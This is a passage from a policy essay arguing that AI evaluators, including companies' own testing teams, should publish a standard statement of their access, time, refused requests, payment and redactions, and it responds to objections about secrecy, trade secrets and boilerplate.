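Evaluators often change prompts many times, and NAAIMES recommends recording what they changed each time, why, and how it affected the results. Because space in the body of the report is limited, that record belongs in an appendix. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* adds that a report should state what sort of user the test represents, since a typical customer and a determined attacker will get different things from a model. The body can explain this along with the purpose of the test.

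An evaluator can complete the statement only if its contract allows it to. A confidentiality agreement could forbid a team from mentioning refused requests, or even from saying it had worked for the company. Both sides should agree on the statement's fields before testing starts, when neither knows whether the result will be embarrassing. OpenAI has already accepted such a term on refused requests in its pilot with Transluce.

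### Why company teams should complete it too

A company's team has the deepest access, so its null results could be the strongest published evidence, depending on how the team used that access. A team that had the weights for six months but ran only two days of chat tests has done a two-day black-box evaluation and should report it as one.

METR's reviews give several examples of missing details. METR recommended that Anthropic describe what kind of access the employees it surveyed had to Opus 4.6, and for how long. Someone who had used the model for an afternoon would know much less about its limits than someone who had worked with it for weeks. In March, METR objected that Anthropic had never said how often, or in what way, the model would have to misbehave before Anthropic concluded that the model had dangerous goals. Without such a threshold, readers can't tell what Anthropic's reassuring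 result rules out.

Some fields would need different answers when a company's own team does the testing. Because that team isn't independent, the entries on choice and payment should cover whether the testers report to the people responsible for the launch and whether they own shares in the company. The entry on review should list who could edit the findings. "Requests refused" would still apply, since a product manager can refuse a colleague's request for another two weeks of testing just as a company can refuse an outsider's.

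If only outside evaluators disclosed the limits on their access, they would look worse for being honest. A reader who saw a page of restrictions on METR's work and nothing about Anthropic's might conclude that Anthropic's tests had no weaknesses. If both disclosed their access, readers could see which differences could explain a gap between their results.

### Objections

Companies and government institutes have good reasons to keep some details of their tests secret. The British AI Security Institute summarises the Canadian institute's position as maximum transparency with "selective disclosure", meaning that it withholds material such as biological or hacking datasets and methods of breaking safeguards. The access statement is compatible with this because it describes the conditions of the test, not its contents. For example, disclosing that a team spent 480 hours with the filters off would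 help an attacker little. Some entries could be more useful to an attacker, such as the precise budget at which an attack on the safeguards began to work. In that case, the evaluator could publish a range and give the exact figure to a regulator.

Trade secrets make it harder to disclose the evidence than the conditions. In the March review, Anthropic could protect its secrets with five redactions in its own report and one rewording in METR's. In METR's October assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, but METR could still say how much was missing. One sentence is often enough to tell readers whether redactions matter. METR wrote in its report on four companies that, except where noted, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". Readers still have to trust METR's judgement of what was important, but they know that METR considered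 it.

Reuel and colleagues note that researchers have historically not taken up documentation that requires them to fill in new forms by hand. Much of this form needs no new work, because software can copy the snapshot, dates, token counts and scaffold from the test's records, and the contract already contains the payment and publication terms. The evaluator has to write only a few entries, mainly the last ones. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points out that the weeks before a launch can be chaotic, with technical faults that spoil some of the planned trials. This is a reason to record conditions automatically during the test, since people under pressure will not remember them accurately afterwards.

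Boilerplate is harder to prevent, because a company's lawyers could settle on a phrase such as "the evaluator received appropriate access" and use it in every report. Most fields in the statement therefore require a number, a date or a named method, and evaluators should write "none" if there were no refusals, so that readers can distinguish this from an omission. Someone also has to reject incomplete statements, or evaluators will face no penalty for writing vaguely to please a client. Gringras and Salahshoor want journal editors and research funders to take on this role for academic papers. For audits of AI companies, Brundage and colleagues propose a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

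Evaluations with the same label can still differ. Two teams might both have access level AL2 when only one has used fine-tuning, and two audits at AAL-1 might examine different risks. A label is still useful to a minister or customer who won't read the whole page, so it is best to print it above the entries that justify it. METR's reviews similarly rate the quality of the reasoning separately from METR's agreement with the conclusion, so a reader can see at once that METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about research automation but found significant faults in the argument for it.

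A fixed form may also be a poor fit for some tests. The AI Security Institute reports that participants in an international discussion thought templates could be useful but questioned how flexible they should be, given the range of evaluations. For example, in a study of whether people can carry out a laboratory procedure with a model's help, a daily token cap matters less than the number of participants and their training. An evaluator could add fields for such a study and explain why others don't apply. The entries on refused requests, payment and publication rights should be compulsory for every test, because they concern the evaluator's relationship with the company rather than the test method.
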